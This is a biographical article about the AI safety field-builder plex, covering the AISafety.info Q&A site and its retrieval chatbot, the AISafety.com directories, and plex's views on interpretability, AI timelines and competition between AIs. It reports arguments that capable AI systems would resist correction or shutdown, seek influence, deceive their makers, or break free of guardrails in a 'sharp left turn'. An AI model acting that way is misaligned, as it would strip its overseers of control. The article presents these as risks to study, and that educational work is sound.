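# plex and the building of AI safety outreach and ecosystem resources

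## plex and the AISafety.info question-and-answer site, 2020 to 2026

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value, including when the systems are far more capable than people. Many who work on it regard failure as an existential risk, meaning that humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future. Besides researchers, the field needs people to teach newcomers, keep directories, find money and run events, work that people in the field call field-building.

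plex is a field-builder who publishes under that handle alone. They write on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early argument about AI alignment took place, and on the EA Forum, which serves effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with the time and money they have. Readers know plex through their public work: the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, which grew out of a project with the name Stampy, and later the directories on AISafety.com and the volunteer group Alignment Ecosystem Development.

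The worry behind the site concerns an AI system that scores every possible outcome and takes whichever action it expects to lead to the highest score. If the score leaves out something people care about, the system will give that thing up for a slightly better score, and nobody knows how to write down everything people care about. Greater capability makes this worse, because staying switched on, gathering resources and avoiding modification help with almost any goal, which gives a capable system a reason to resist correction. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety and started the Stampy project, made this case to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021). The project is named after Miles's stock example, a machine that harms everyone else in order to collect stamps.

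### From a Discord bot to a bank of answers

Stampy began as a bot on Miles's server on Discord, a group chat service. By May 2021, when Miles described it to Greenberg, the server had about 100 members, all paying supporters of the videos. The bot scanned the YouTube comments for questions and copied them into a channel on the server, where members discussed them and drafted replies. Other members put a stamp emoji on drafts they thought were good. Once a draft had enough stamps, the bot posted it on YouTube as a reply.

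Each member had a karma score, and a stamp from someone with a high score carried more weight. The written summary of *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* compares the scheme to PageRank, Google's early method of ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more than a link from an obscure one. One stamp from a trusted member could therefore outweigh several from newcomers, though the summary gives no formula. In comments on the EA Forum, plex suggested a similar idea on a larger scale. Users could sync their voting history with a system called the EigenKarma Network, and its trust scores would help decide which posts appeared on the forum's front page. Such a network has to store whom each person trusts, and plex knew of no way to hide that perfectly, so they wanted it to be opt-in and expected it to leave out negative votes.

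The group next built up a wiki of questions and answers. In an early trial in Norway, four students from the effective altruism group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, all very new to AI, wrote answers for three hours a week over six weeks. According to *Student project for engaging with AI alignment*, the students found that writing for a real audience held their attention better and so taught them more, and the developers added features after seeing how the students used the software. This is thin evidence, since it comes from four volunteers rating their own experience. plex helped write the project description, sent out invitations to Miles's server, and offered an onboarding call to anyone who wanted to run the same project elsewhere.

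A wiki also needs questions, and beginners are often embarrassed to ask them. The team therefore ran a series of threads on LessWrong and the EA Forum that invited any question about the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason and act across most domains as people can), including "dumb" ones. The organisers told askers they needed no background and did not have to search for an answer first. They asked other readers to think hard before downvoting, and asked answerers to link to any existing Stampy answer and improve it if it fell short. The team reused thread material on the site.

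Some exchanges went beyond the basics. One commenter asked why alignment researchers talk about human values and leave out animals. Several people replied that the hard part is aligning a system to anyone at all. Miles added that a single person already has conflicting wants, so going from one person to many changes the degree of the problem but not its kind. The commenter was unpersuaded and guessed that success with one person would solve less than a fifth of the problem, since many people would happily use an obedient AI to harm others. An answer bank that prints only the majority reply would hide unresolved disagreements like this one. plex also answered questions in the threads. When a reader suggested an anonymous form for people too shy to post, plex offered to set one up the next time unless someone else wanted to handle the incoming questions.

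Some people told the team that a cartoonish stamp collector would not seem serious enough to serious readers, so the developers built a plainer version of the site, called Alignment.Wiki. They already expected to move again, to aisafety.info. In April 2023, the slides *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023) listed that address beside the older stampy.ai. *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones) [July 2023]* (2023) also promoted the site under the new name.

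### Paid editors and the soft launch

Volunteers had built the software and written the first answers in their free time. To get better text, the team began to pay for distillation, which means rewriting research or scattered arguments as short explanations for newcomers. The announcement of the first *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing, working with each other and with Miles. Rick Schwall of Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a small funder, had approached the team and paid for the fellowship. A second three-month fellowship followed.

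The announcement also explained the site's design. Most FAQs are either too long for readers to find their question or too short to include it, so AISafety.info opens with a few example questions. When a reader clicks on one, the answer unfolds and related questions appear. A search box matches questions by meaning as well as by exact words, and a reader who finds nothing can ask the editors for a new answer.

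An answer starts as a Google document with the question as its title. Fellows and volunteers draft and revise it there, and the team's software copies the finished text to the site. Coda, an online tool that combines documents and databases, is used to organize the collection. An edit button beside each published answer opens its document, where any reader can leave comments and suggestions for the editors. This setup also made it easy to add other people's writing. When another forum user published a set of explanations, plex asked whether AISafety.info could have them as seed content. The files only had to be moved to the right folder and retitled as questions, and the editors would keep them up to date.

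In the autumn of 2023 the team judged the site ready for a limited public launch. They reported 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, and asked readers of the two forums for criticism before a full launch through Miles's YouTube channel. They also wanted more writers. Volunteers had already met for a weekend in late August, after the call *Join Stampy's AISafety.info Writing & Editing Hackathon*, and another writing weekend was planned for October 6–9.

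The sharpest criticism came from a reader who was not an AI expert and who read the start of the section for newcomers as if they knew nothing about the subject. The reader objected that the text called AI systems "increasingly capable" without saying what they were capable of or what kind of systems they were, and that it said AI might soon reach superhuman skill without explaining how. The text then warned of human extinction, and the reader thought the site would probably lose anyone who did not understand the fundamentals of AI by that point. This was a serious complaint because the site aimed at all audiences. The team accepted it and said they would probably add some text and links, but pointed out that an introduction that justifies every claim becomes too long to serve as one. The same reader disliked having a dotted underline and pop-up definition on every occurrence of a term such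 as AGI. The team thought this was reasonable, but noted that people might see an unexplained term and not realise that it had been defined at an earlier mention.

Another reader found the unfolding questions confusing because closing an answer did not close the questions that had opened beneath it, every click added clutter, and nothing showed which question had led to which. The team agreed and said they already planned to change this. The reader also complained that unrelated questions appeared at random. The team did not accept this, but asked for an example in case there was a bug. A third reader wanted the page to scroll so that a newly opened answer was fully in view, and the team replied that the flaw was impossible to ignore once pointed out.

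The team had listed factual and logical errors first among the feedback they wanted, but none of these readers named one. Corrections to single answers may have gone into the documents instead. The public thread is therefore weak evidence about the site's accuracy, though it was quite informative about whether a stranger could use the site.

The team described its own worries to possible donors in AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI to all audiences*. The answers might never become good enough for a full launch. The views common among AI safety researchers might be wrong, in which case a clear summary would spread the mistake. Or readers might learn that AI will be very powerful but not that alignment is hard, which could make them keener to build it. Asked about traffic, Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, reported 15,000 unique visitors in the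 previous 30 days and added that this was weak evidence about the longer term. The figure also didn't measure whether anyone had understood the arguments better or gone on to work in the field.

### The chatbot

Written answers cover common questions, but the team wanted a program that could answer rarer ones from the research literature. Part of the push came from ArthurB, a LessWrong user who offered $5,000 for a chatbot that could take people quickly through the familiar bad arguments about alignment. Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee presented one attempt in *Introducing AlignmentSearch*. A programmer who worked with the Stampy group made another in a couple of days, and explained in *Chatbot with Your Data* (2023) that most of the parts already existed from earlier work on software that extracts answers from text. The AISafety.info team then built on AlignmentSearch, and markov announced the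 resulting prototype in *AI Safety Chatbot*, posted on LessWrong on December 22, 2023.

The chatbot depends on the Alignment Research Dataset, a collection of books, papers and blog posts about alignment that began at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on research projects in teams. The AISafety.info team pruned the collection for quality and set up a process that regularly fetches new articles from chosen sources. *AI Safety Chatbot* describes how the system gets from this library to an answer:

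1. The software cuts every document into passages of a fixed size.
2. A model from OpenAI turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map of meanings. Passages about similar things get nearby positions, even when they share few words.
3. When someone types a question, the system finds the stored passages whose meaning is closest to it. Programs of this kind usually measure closeness by the angle between two lists of numbers, with a smaller angle meaning a closer match.
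4. The system puts those passages into a prompt, together with instructions on how to structure the answer and cite sources.
5. A language model, at launch OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, writes the answer, with links to the documents that the passages came from.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A language model alone can draw only on its training data, but with this method it also receives text relevant to the question, including articles published after its training ended. Users could choose among three levels of difficulty, which changed the instructions in the prompt but not the passages. The interface also added one-sentence definitions of jargon, written by people.

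Each step can go wrong. A fixed-size cut may separate a claim from the sentence that qualifies it. The search may return passages that are on the question's topic but do not answer it. The dataset may include a weak or outdated source, which the model may then repeat. Even with good passages, the model may make claims they do not support, and a link to a real paper will make those claims look better founded than they are. Readers still have to check the cited sources themselves. The team warned at launch that the prototype could be inaccurate despite its references, and repeated the warning in AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, writing that the chatbot "will sometimes hallucinate".

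How often it did so is unknown, because the launch announcement didn't include an error rate. A reader suggested that users could tell the bot about its mistakes, since the team kept logs of every conversation, but the developers replied that they had no process for finding such remarks in the logs. They planned to add thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but had not yet built them.

A later change in when Stampy uses generated text probably improved reliability more than any adjustment of prompts. In the December 2023 prototype, the language model always wrote the first answer, and human-written answers appeared below it as suggested follow-up questions. In the arrangement that AISafety.info describes, Stampy gives a human-written answer if one matches the question and generates text only when none does. The editors' answers therefore cover the most common questions, and the risk of the model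 making things up is confined to rare ones.

### Who did what, and the site's finances

AISafety.info's 2023 funding application assigned quality control to Miles. Kaas had been leading the fellows and developing ways to keep the answers accurate and engaging. Chris Canal was to lead the developers, who had until then done what they could in their free time. The application called plex "the glue holding the project together" for the previous two and a half years, which puts the start of that role in early 2021. Funding applications tend to be complimentary, but this description fits other records of plex's work, which show a coordinator's tasks: onboarding calls, replies in the question threads and requests for other people's material. The application does not credit plex with starting the project, leading the writing or building the software.

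plex has listed AISafety.info and its chatbot among the results of quite a few years of self-funded work, and wrote of the Alignment Research Dataset as something "we maintain". The plural matters, since the list could otherwise pass for a record of one person's output. Self-funding also set plex apart from the paid writers. By the time of the soft launch the project had received about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, and both sums were for writing fellowships. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for a further fellowship but had not accepted a larger request to pay developers.

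That money did not last. In an online appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the AISafety.info team told donors that "Stampy is about to die". A skeleton crew was spending $6,000 a month instead of the usual $12,000. It had committed to finishing a video with Miles and an improved chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established alignment organisation in Berkeley. New articles, translations and short videos would have to wait for donations. The team was asking for $40,000, enough for three or four months, and had raised $395, about one day's spending at the usual rate. The appeal is undated, so it is unclear from it whether the site was still short of money at any particular point in 2026.

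## From scattered lists to AISafety.com, 2022 to 2026

Readers whom AISafety.info had convinced that AI was dangerous would next want to know how to help. People across the field had already compiled lists of courses, local groups, funders and jobs, but newcomers had trouble finding these lists, and many went out of date once their creators turned to other things. Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), the volunteer group that plex organised, set out to bring the lists together and keep them accurate.

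Some of the group's early tools helped field-builders find each other. LessWrong's page on field-building carried an invitation to a private Slack, which anyone working on the alignment ecosystem could ask to join by sending plex an overview of their work. A commenter who pointed people to this Slack was also helping to launch two more groups, one for software engineers and one for grantmakers who could show they had directed at least $10,000 to alignment. Entry rules like these keep a group useful to its members but can shut out people who have not started yet. AED also held monthly calls to find volunteers. On one call, plex offered to discuss current projects, projects that somebody could found, and what each person might do.

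Each public list had its own website. On aisafety.training, plex published a timeline of courses and programmes, using a database from AI Safety Support, another field-building organisation. AED volunteers made aisafety.community, a list of groups. Jakub Kraus kept a directory of talks and videos at aisafety.video. The addresses were easy to remember, but newcomers had to learn of each one separately.

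### The map

In April 2023 Hamish Doodles published a map of the AI safety field at aisafety.world. plex had got the project started, and Nonlinear, a nonprofit that funds and coaches people working on AI risk, paid for it with a bounty. Doodles drew the field as an illustrated landscape, with places such as a Resource Rock. Visitors could hover over an organisation, podcast or funder to read a short description, and click to reach its site. The entries came from a public spreadsheet, where anyone could suggest corrections in comments. Doodles also took suggestions through a form and a Discord channel.

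One reader, who thought the field undervalued coordination work, asked how Doodles planned to pay for it in future. Doodles replied that the bounty had funded the map and that they knew of no further plans. A bounty suits a drawing, which somebody can finish, better than a directory, which needs updating as organisations open, close and change what they do.

The replacement came two years later. In *Map of AI Safety v2*, Bryce Robertson (2025) wrote that the first map had become a popular reference tool but that user feedback had shown plenty of room for improvement. The new version sorted its entries into 16 categories, including governance, forecasting, funding, and training and education, and had a graveyard for discontinued projects. The team also put the map's entries in a searchable list below it. Robertson thanked plex and three other contributors.

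Four days after the launch, a reader asked whether Robertson had deliberately left out the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which funds reporting on AI through fellowships and grants. Robertson replied within 18 hours that the omission was a mistake, that Tarbell was already in the site's list of funders, and that he had now added it to the map. The map later showed it under both training and funding. The error occurred because the funder list and the map were kept separately, so adding Tarbell to the list did not add it to the map. Robertson also looked for additions himself. When the founders of Trajectory Labs, an AI safety office in Toronto, announced it on the EA Forum, he replied that he had put it on the map.

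The 16 categories mostly sort organisations by the kind of work they do, which helps someone who wants a grant or a job in policy. In March 2026 the map listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under both empirical research and capabilities research, which is work that makes AI more powerful. A newcomer could see from this that some large employers of safety researchers are also building the systems those researchers worry about. The capabilities label is easy to misread, though, because the category included both xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Cyborgism, a strategy for speeding up alignment research with AI tools that leave people in charge.

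Sorting organisations by activity does not show which danger each one is trying to prevent. The empirical research category included Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks; Palisade Research, which tests whether AI can hack and whether people can control it; and Compassion in Machine Learning, which tries to make AI kinder to all sentient beings. In *Mapping AI safety orgs to threat models*, a forum user asked whether anyone had matched organisations to failure modes such as misuse, deceptive alignment (an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals) or a gradual loss of human influence. The user wanted to know which threats had few people working on them, and suggested the existing map as a starting point.

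Such a map would be more useful to funders but much harder to keep accurate. An outsider can usually tell from a website that a group runs a fellowship, but deciding which threat a piece of interpretability research addresses takes judgement, and two researchers in the same group may disagree. Funders also can't find the gaps by counting entries, because the searchable list gives John Wentworth, an independent researcher, the same sort of short description as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley.

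### A list of lists

By the time of the second map, AED's lists had moved to a single site, AISafety.com. Its owner, Søren Elverlin, had founded a Danish AI safety group in 2016 and bought the domain in 2017. Elverlin, plex and colleagues launched the site in May 2024 as a "list-of-lists" that community members would maintain (*AISafety.com*, 2024). They also wanted it to lead newcomers from understanding the problem to working on it.

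AED had supplied most of the contents. According to the launch post, *AISafety.com*, the communities, events, projects, funders and map all came from AED's existing lists. The reading guide came from AISafety.info, and the jobs came from the board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The post listed Elverlin as project owner and funder, Melissa Samworth as designer, and Robertson as responsible for testing and resources. plex, who co-wrote the post, was listed first among 18 volunteers.

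Other descriptions of plex's role differ. In April 2023 Doodles credited plex with starting the map project, and in April 2025 Robertson thanked them as one of four contributors to its successor. A preview copy of the site's *About us* page, from April 2026, lists plex as "Founder, advisor". The text under plex's name was still placeholder Latin, so the title may not have been final. The accounts are consistent if "founder" refers to AED and the lists it started. The word fits the website less well, since Elverlin owned the domain for years before the launch and paid for the site himself.

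plex also handed the leadership of AED to Robertson. Robertson describes himself on the EA Forum as leading the group, and by April 2025 he was the one announcing changes to the site, answering readers and entering their corrections. "Advisor" would be a natural title for someone in plex's position after such a handover.

Some of the lists were still hard to find after they were brought together. In *New homepage for AI safety resources*, published in autumn 2025, the team admitted that the old home page "basically just threw a bunch of resources at the user". They redesigned it to direct people to the lists most relevant to them, and added a menu at the top showing every page. The team was also considering a chatbot that would ask about a person's goals, skills and location and then suggest resources.

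A version of the home page from spring 2026, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, went further and recommended a first choice in some categories. It suggested BlueDot Impact's introductory courses to people who wanted to learn, and a public Slack with thousands of members to those who wanted company. This helps beginners facing a long list, but the editors are now giving advice as well as keeping a directory, and a poor recommendation does more damage than a poor entry far down the page.

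In April 2026, Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues added an eleventh page to the site, for people who want to found an organisation (*Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, 2026). It lists incubators, investors, articles and fiscal sponsors, which are charities that receive money and handle paperwork for projects without a legal body of their own. Ryan Kidd had the idea after repeatedly sending the same links to potential founders.

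Around August the team rebuilt one of its oldest lists. The page had been little more than a set of tables embedded from Airtable, an online database, according to the team's *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*. Events and training programmes now have separate pages, which have begun to include costs, stipends and how experienced applicants should be. Another list covers recurring programmes, so that people who miss a deadline can see what is likely to run again. The team invited designers, developers and other volunteers to work on the site at its yearly hackathon, planned for 17–20 September 2026 in Blackpool, England.

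### Keeping the lists current

At first the team updated entries whenever somebody happened to learn of a change. By April 2025 Robertson had added a schedule of regular checks, which he described as a minimum:

| Page | Regular checks |
|---|---|
| Events and training | New listings twice a week; dates and application deadlines every two weeks |
| Funders | Whether applications are open, every two weeks; full sweep every three months |
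| Map | Broken links every month; full sweep every three months |
| Courses, communities and advisers | Full sweep every three months |
| Volunteer projects | Full sweep every three months; request to project owners every six months |
| Donation guide | Broken links every three months; full review every six months |
| Jobs | Automatic updates from the 80,000 Hours job board |

The team most often checks the information that goes out of date fastest. A course may stay the same for a year, but a wrong deadline can cause someone to miss out on a programme. Subscribers get the new listings in a weekly newsletter, *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026). Its issue of 5 June 2026 had five events and twelve training programmes, while the issue a week earlier had eight events and no programmes. One issue that June listed a contest to build lie detectors for language models, a research residency in Beijing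 and a protest outside the offices of AI companies in San Francisco.

Old lists of project ideas needed a different kind of check, because an idea can become outdated while its link still works. Before adding ideas from forum posts that were about two years old, Robertson wrote to the people who had posted them to ask what they would change.

When he announced the schedule, one reader objected that hardly anyone would know about it. The "last updated" date was so hard to find that the reader had been about to suggest adding one. Robertson moved it to just below each page's title. On the home page in spring 2026, the dates ranged from one day to one week old, so somebody was evidently still making changes. But readers can't tell from a recent date which entries the team has checked.

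Another reader wanted the funders page to show what share of applications each funder had approved in the past year. The reader argued that many people thinking of entering the field worry about whether they can get funding, and that even one figure per funder would help. Robertson wondered whether low approval rates would put people off. The reader replied that they had met many people, often software engineers with families or other financial commitments, who would not take the risk without some idea of their chances, but had met nobody who was overconfident. Robertson recorded this as useful feedback. Approval rates could still mislead, because a strong applicant's chances at a fund that attracts many weak applications are better than its approval rate suggests.

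### Staff and money

AISafety.com began with very little money. In 2024 Elverlin was funding it himself, volunteers did much of the work, and the team said it did not accept donations. By April 2026, according to the preview copy of *About us*, the project had one full-time and one part-time employee (1.25 full-time equivalents) and more than 30 volunteers. It ran on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also covered costs such as web hosting.

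The funder's own record is close to that figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommended $91,000 for AED's general support, which was to come from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn through Ashgro, AED's fiscal sponsor. To reach such figures, the fund asks each evaluator to estimate how much good further money would do at each applicant, and asks Tallinn how far to trust each evaluator. Software then works out how the money would be divided under many combinations of those judgements. Six evaluators in the main group accounted for $86,000 of AED's total, and three in a group concerned with freedom accounted for the other $5,000. The whole round came to $34.33 million, of which AED's share was about a quarter of one per cent.

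Even with salaried staff, some work still relied on volunteers and went slowly. In a comment on *Building and maintaining the Alignment Ecosystem*, a proposal on the charitable funding site Manifund, plex wrote that a careers site mostly needed writing and editing. Volunteers had made some progress, plex said, but a full-time contractor would be much faster. plex suggested sponsoring one of AISafety.info's writing fellows, because the two sites automatically shared text and one salary would improve both. The Long-Term Future Fund had already helped pay for those fellowships.

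The team has since dropped its rule against donations, and Alignment Ecosystem Development now has a fundraiser to maintain and improve *AISafety.com*. Its general donation page also lists AISafety.info, web addresses reserved for future projects, and an online course on the theory of goal-directed systems among its main work. Broader support would be valuable because a single funder pays both salaries, and one bad grant round could leave nobody to carry out the checks.

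Relying on one funder also creates a conflict of interest, though probably a mild one. On the spring 2026 home page, the team recommended the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the best source of money for medium to large projects. The advice is easy to defend, given how much the fund distributes, and the team wrote in *About us* that it bases decisions only on expected impact. Newcomers would still benefit from knowing who funds the team.

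### Who uses the site

The team's most informative evidence about how people used the site came from its own research before the 2025 redesign. Many regular users knew of only one or two of the site's ten pages, and often found others useful when the team showed them. The team did not report in its announcement how many people took part. But the finding is believable because it was unflattering, and it pointed to a fault the team could fix. Because it concerns regular users, it provides little evidence about people who visited once, felt overwhelmed and left.

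Someone from AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organisation that holds calls with people who want to help and directs them to suitable resources, commented on the redesign. The commenter wrote that the organisation's advisers shared AISafety.com more often than any other resource and could build about a third of their calls around a guided tour of it. This is good evidence that the site is useful to people who advise others. The commenter did not say how many callers there were, or how many of them went on to take a course or join a group.

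A reader of the launch post had expected the same pattern. The team had asked for "brutally honest" estimates, and the reader put the chance of sending the site to someone else at 90 per cent. The reader thought they were unlikely to use it much themselves because they already knew many of the resources. Visitor counts could miss much of this use, since an adviser may look something up once and pass it on to many people. The team did not give visitor numbers in its posts about the launch, the second map or the redesign.

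The clearest case of a visitor acting on what they found comes from a LessWrong comment on the announcement of the second map. The user was unsure whether the map was useful, but said the donation guide had led them to give a small sum to AI safety. They had nearly missed the link because it looked like ordinary text. Robertson explained that the links had become harder to see when the team brightened the text around them, and said they would look for ways to make the links stand out.

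## plex's view of the alignment problem and of the field's research, 2024 to 2025

Some of the organisations that newcomers find through AISafety.com work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it turns input into output. plex thinks the field puts far too much effort into this research, and that AI companies can use the results to build stronger models. plex argued this in a short October 2024 post, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*.

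### The rocket analogy

plex was surprised that the space race took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes very similar technology to landing one on a Soviet city. plex wondered how much more enthusiastic the Apollo scientists were because they could see their work as a great scientific endeavour.

plex suspects that something similar has happened in alignment. A researcher who looks inside a model for signs of danger may also notice that it does something inefficiently, and a company that fixes the inefficiency gets a more capable model. As an example, plex cited the designers of Hyena, an architecture meant to avoid the steep rise in cost that standard language models face as texts get longer. They had used interpretability benchmarks to guide their design. plex extended the charge to research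 on obedience, which makes models do what people ask, since ChatGPT could not have reached 100 million users so fast if it had been no help to them.

The post also tries to explain why newcomers choose this work. People copy those who seem to be doing well, and interpretability researchers have good salaries, confidence and a growing number of colleagues. An older group of alignment researchers has much less of all three. They say the problem is hard and expect to need a lot of careful philosophy and mathematics. Many training programmes reinforce the trend by preparing people for prestigious jobs. plex therefore asked readers to form their own view of the problem before taking a job with "safety" in the title. This advice is in slight tension with plex's own projects, because a directory of jobs and training programmes also makes the popular routes easier to find.

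plex would think interpretability insufficient even if companies gained nothing from it. They expect a "sharp left turn", when a system becomes capable enough to reflect on itself and its guardrails, and the methods that kept weaker systems safe all fail together. plex allowed that interpretability might help people control a slightly superhuman system while that system worked out how to align stronger ones. But they saw no plans to switch to the different style of research this would need, and little effort to keep useful findings from the teams building stronger models.

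Commenters suggested that interpretability is also popular because it prepares people for ordinary machine-learning jobs and because AI companies can easily judge its quality using skills they already have. In a later review, plex acknowledged that the post had left out these reasons, but mostly stood by its main claim. The omission matters more than plex allowed, because if students want employable skills and companies fund what they know how to assess, interpretability would have grown even without improving any models. The Hyena example shows that the research can feed into more efficient models, but not how often it does.

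Another reader defended the historical half of the comparison, arguing that NASA's satellite work had probably helped the military too, but noted that spacesuits and life-support systems turned out to be pretty useless for war. Interpretability may be just as mixed, and plex did say that some of it might be good for the world. plex's test was to ask who will cite the work, which is less likely to mislead than asking whether one can imagine a good use for it.

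plex made a similar complaint about benchmarks in early 2025, in comments that LessWrong collects under *All of plex's Comments + Replies*. The research group Epoch AI had produced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI that contributors had not known about. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. A defender pointed to a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on them. plex replied that this missed most of the concern, because a company that can run a good test on many small models learns which design changes work. Another commenter agreed that Epoch had made a mistake but thought the value of informing the world probably outweighed any acceleration. plex gave that view less than a 15 per cent chance of being right.

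### Two estimates from early 2025

How much acceleration matters depends partly on how much time is left. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that the "time horizon" of the best models had been doubling about every seven months. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task.

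Within about two weeks, plex commented that the growth had recently sped up, around when people in research jobs began to talk more about getting value from AI coding assistants. They thought the obvious explanation was that AI was now speeding up AI research, in which case the faster rate would last. At that rate, AI systems would be able to do 8-hour tasks in about March 2026 and one-month tasks around mid-2027. plex did not expect humanity to keep meaningful control for long once AI systems could do a month's work.

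Garrett Baker, a LessWrong user, replied by pointing to the error bars on METR's graph. Another commenter had found that current models still had trouble with simple conditional statements in code, and doubted that METR's timed tasks resembled real programming. The causal explanation was also weak, because companies had begun training models to reason at length during the same period, which could have raised the scores without any help from coding assistants.

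Even so, the first date held up. A review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. This is 50% longer than plex had forecast for March.

The number is less exact than it looks. METR gave its human testers at most eight hours, so a 12-hour horizon is longer than any task they could have finished in a single timed attempt. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) listed errors in both directions. The best engineers would be faster than the people it timed, which would shorten the estimated task lengths, but counting failed human attempts, which METR left out, would lengthen them. METR also warned that people cannot necessarily hand over every task shorter than the horizon to AI, since some jobs are only worth automating at a success rate of 98 per cent or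 more.

The mid-2027 date requires much faster progress than METR first measured. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 8 hours to a month takes about 4.4 doublings. plex's two dates leave about 15 months, which requires one doubling about every three and a half months. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, one-month tasks would arrive in the autumn of 2028. If the starting point is 12 hours in February 2026, plex's date requires a doubling only about every four months. The review of METR's paper gives a range of 2027 to 2031 for month-long tasks, so plex's date is near the early end.

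The one-month mark may also matter less than plex assumed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* argues that most long projects consist of shorter tasks. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work could make steady progress on projects of any size, and the loss of control that plex fears could begin before anyone measures a one-month horizon.

In another comment from early 2025, plex guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought forward the arrival of dangerous AI by zero to eight months. They gave about 55 per cent of the weight to Anthropic attracting people who would otherwise have refused to work for a company building frontier models, or done so less enthusiastically, and about 30 per cent to the added pressure on companies to race each other.

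plex also credited Anthropic with improving the odds of a good outcome. The improvement would be large if people can align superhuman AI without "strong technical philosophy", and smaller if they can't. *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, a LessWrong post from the same period, explains the term as the ability to reason about abstract concepts with extreme precision, using definitions that still hold when a far more knowledgeable system puts them under pressure. When someone asked how likely it was that alignment could do without this, plex answered "<5%?", but added that AI systems might do most of the philosophical work. One reader put the chance at 20 per cent and thought Anthropic was a mild net benefit.

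Others start from nearly the opposite position. According to the same post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic gave about a 5 per cent chance that aligning superhuman AI would need a pause of ten years or more. A commenter gave a similar figure and argued that people only need to build an AI trustworthy enough to take over the research. The two 5 per cent estimates do not directly contradict each other, because needing philosophy is different from needing a ten-year pause. But the difference in starting positions helps explain why plex and Anthropic's staff can disagree about whether the same research is enough. plex did not show how they arrived at their range of months, which includes the possibility that Anthropic caused no acceleration.

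### Competition and the place of humans

plex's fullest account of the danger comes from a 2025 conversation with Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, who works on ways for large groups to find agreement. The two had disagreed in the comments under one of Tang's posts, and plex suggested a call. plex and Tang published the transcript, in which plex argues for what they call convergent consequentialism: the expected tendency of capable, competing agents to become stronger optimisers that seek influence.

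In plex's argument, an agent considers possible futures and acts to bring about the ones it prefers. A more capable agent sees further ahead and is better at bringing those futures about. It can also move into positions that give it still more control, so an early lead tends to grow. plex therefore expects humans who share a world with far more capable agents to lose their influence quickly, unless strong principles protect them.

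Tang tested this against the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels where vast artificial Minds enjoy looking after people. plex considers the Culture a fairly successful utopia, but thinks it works because the Minds share values and would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive. If each Mind pursued only its own interests, those that devoted fewer resources to humans would gradually outcompete the rest. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 conscious humans would only lead the Minds to comply using as few resources as possible.

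Suppose, for example, that two AI-run organisations start out equal, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other spends some of its income on people and grows by 9 per cent. The first will be about two and a half times as large after 100 years and nearly 100 times as large after 500. This happens only if the cost of caring for people never goes away and nobody punishes the organisation that avoids it, and it is slow when the cost is small. plex expects many steps in quick succession, so they think the whole process might take only a few years. That expectation depends on their view of how fast AI will improve and does not follow from competition alone.

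Tang's main reply was symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms merge into a larger one that depends on its parts. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that a larger cell absorbed. Tang suggested that people could likewise keep a kind of agency inside a larger system. In a later talk that mentions the conversation with plex, Tang cited Yuval Noah Harari's argument that wheat domesticated farmers too, as an example of a slower community aligning a faster one.

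plex answered that the larger agents that ignored human input would win, because the humans would be "an unnecessary appendage". The biological examples do little to meet this objection. Cells keep their mitochondria because they need the energy, and farmers look after wheat because they eat it. plex had earlier endorsed a passage arguing that economies and states serve people largely because they need them, and will serve them less once human thinking is no longer useful. Tang would have to show what people could offer that a superhuman system could not get more cheaply elsewhere.

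### Whether bounded systems stay bounded

Tang proposed reaching advanced AI in stages. Societies would first learn to align the systems they already have, such as social media recommendation algorithms, and use them to help people coordinate better. Well-coordinated communities would then build "Kamis", local AI stewards that care only about their own community and nobody can manipulate into doing anything else.

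plex liked every stage except the last. They think a fairly powerful system with some ability to change itself will tend to think more clearly and gain more influence, so its limits will not last. Either people will notice that they can't make a powerful Kami stay bounded, or some group will fail to notice and build one anyway.

Tang hoped that investors would turn away from unbounded systems once it was common knowledge that bounded ones gave better returns. Building an unbounded system would then look as irresponsible as making Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. plex thought unbounded systems would earn much more, since many people would happily ask an AI to build them a billion-dollar company and leave it to do the work. plex attributed the end of Freon to public pressure and reasonably good substitutes. Tang replied that the substitutes were not ready when governments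 agreed to phase Freon out, and that the deadline in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, forced companies to develop them.

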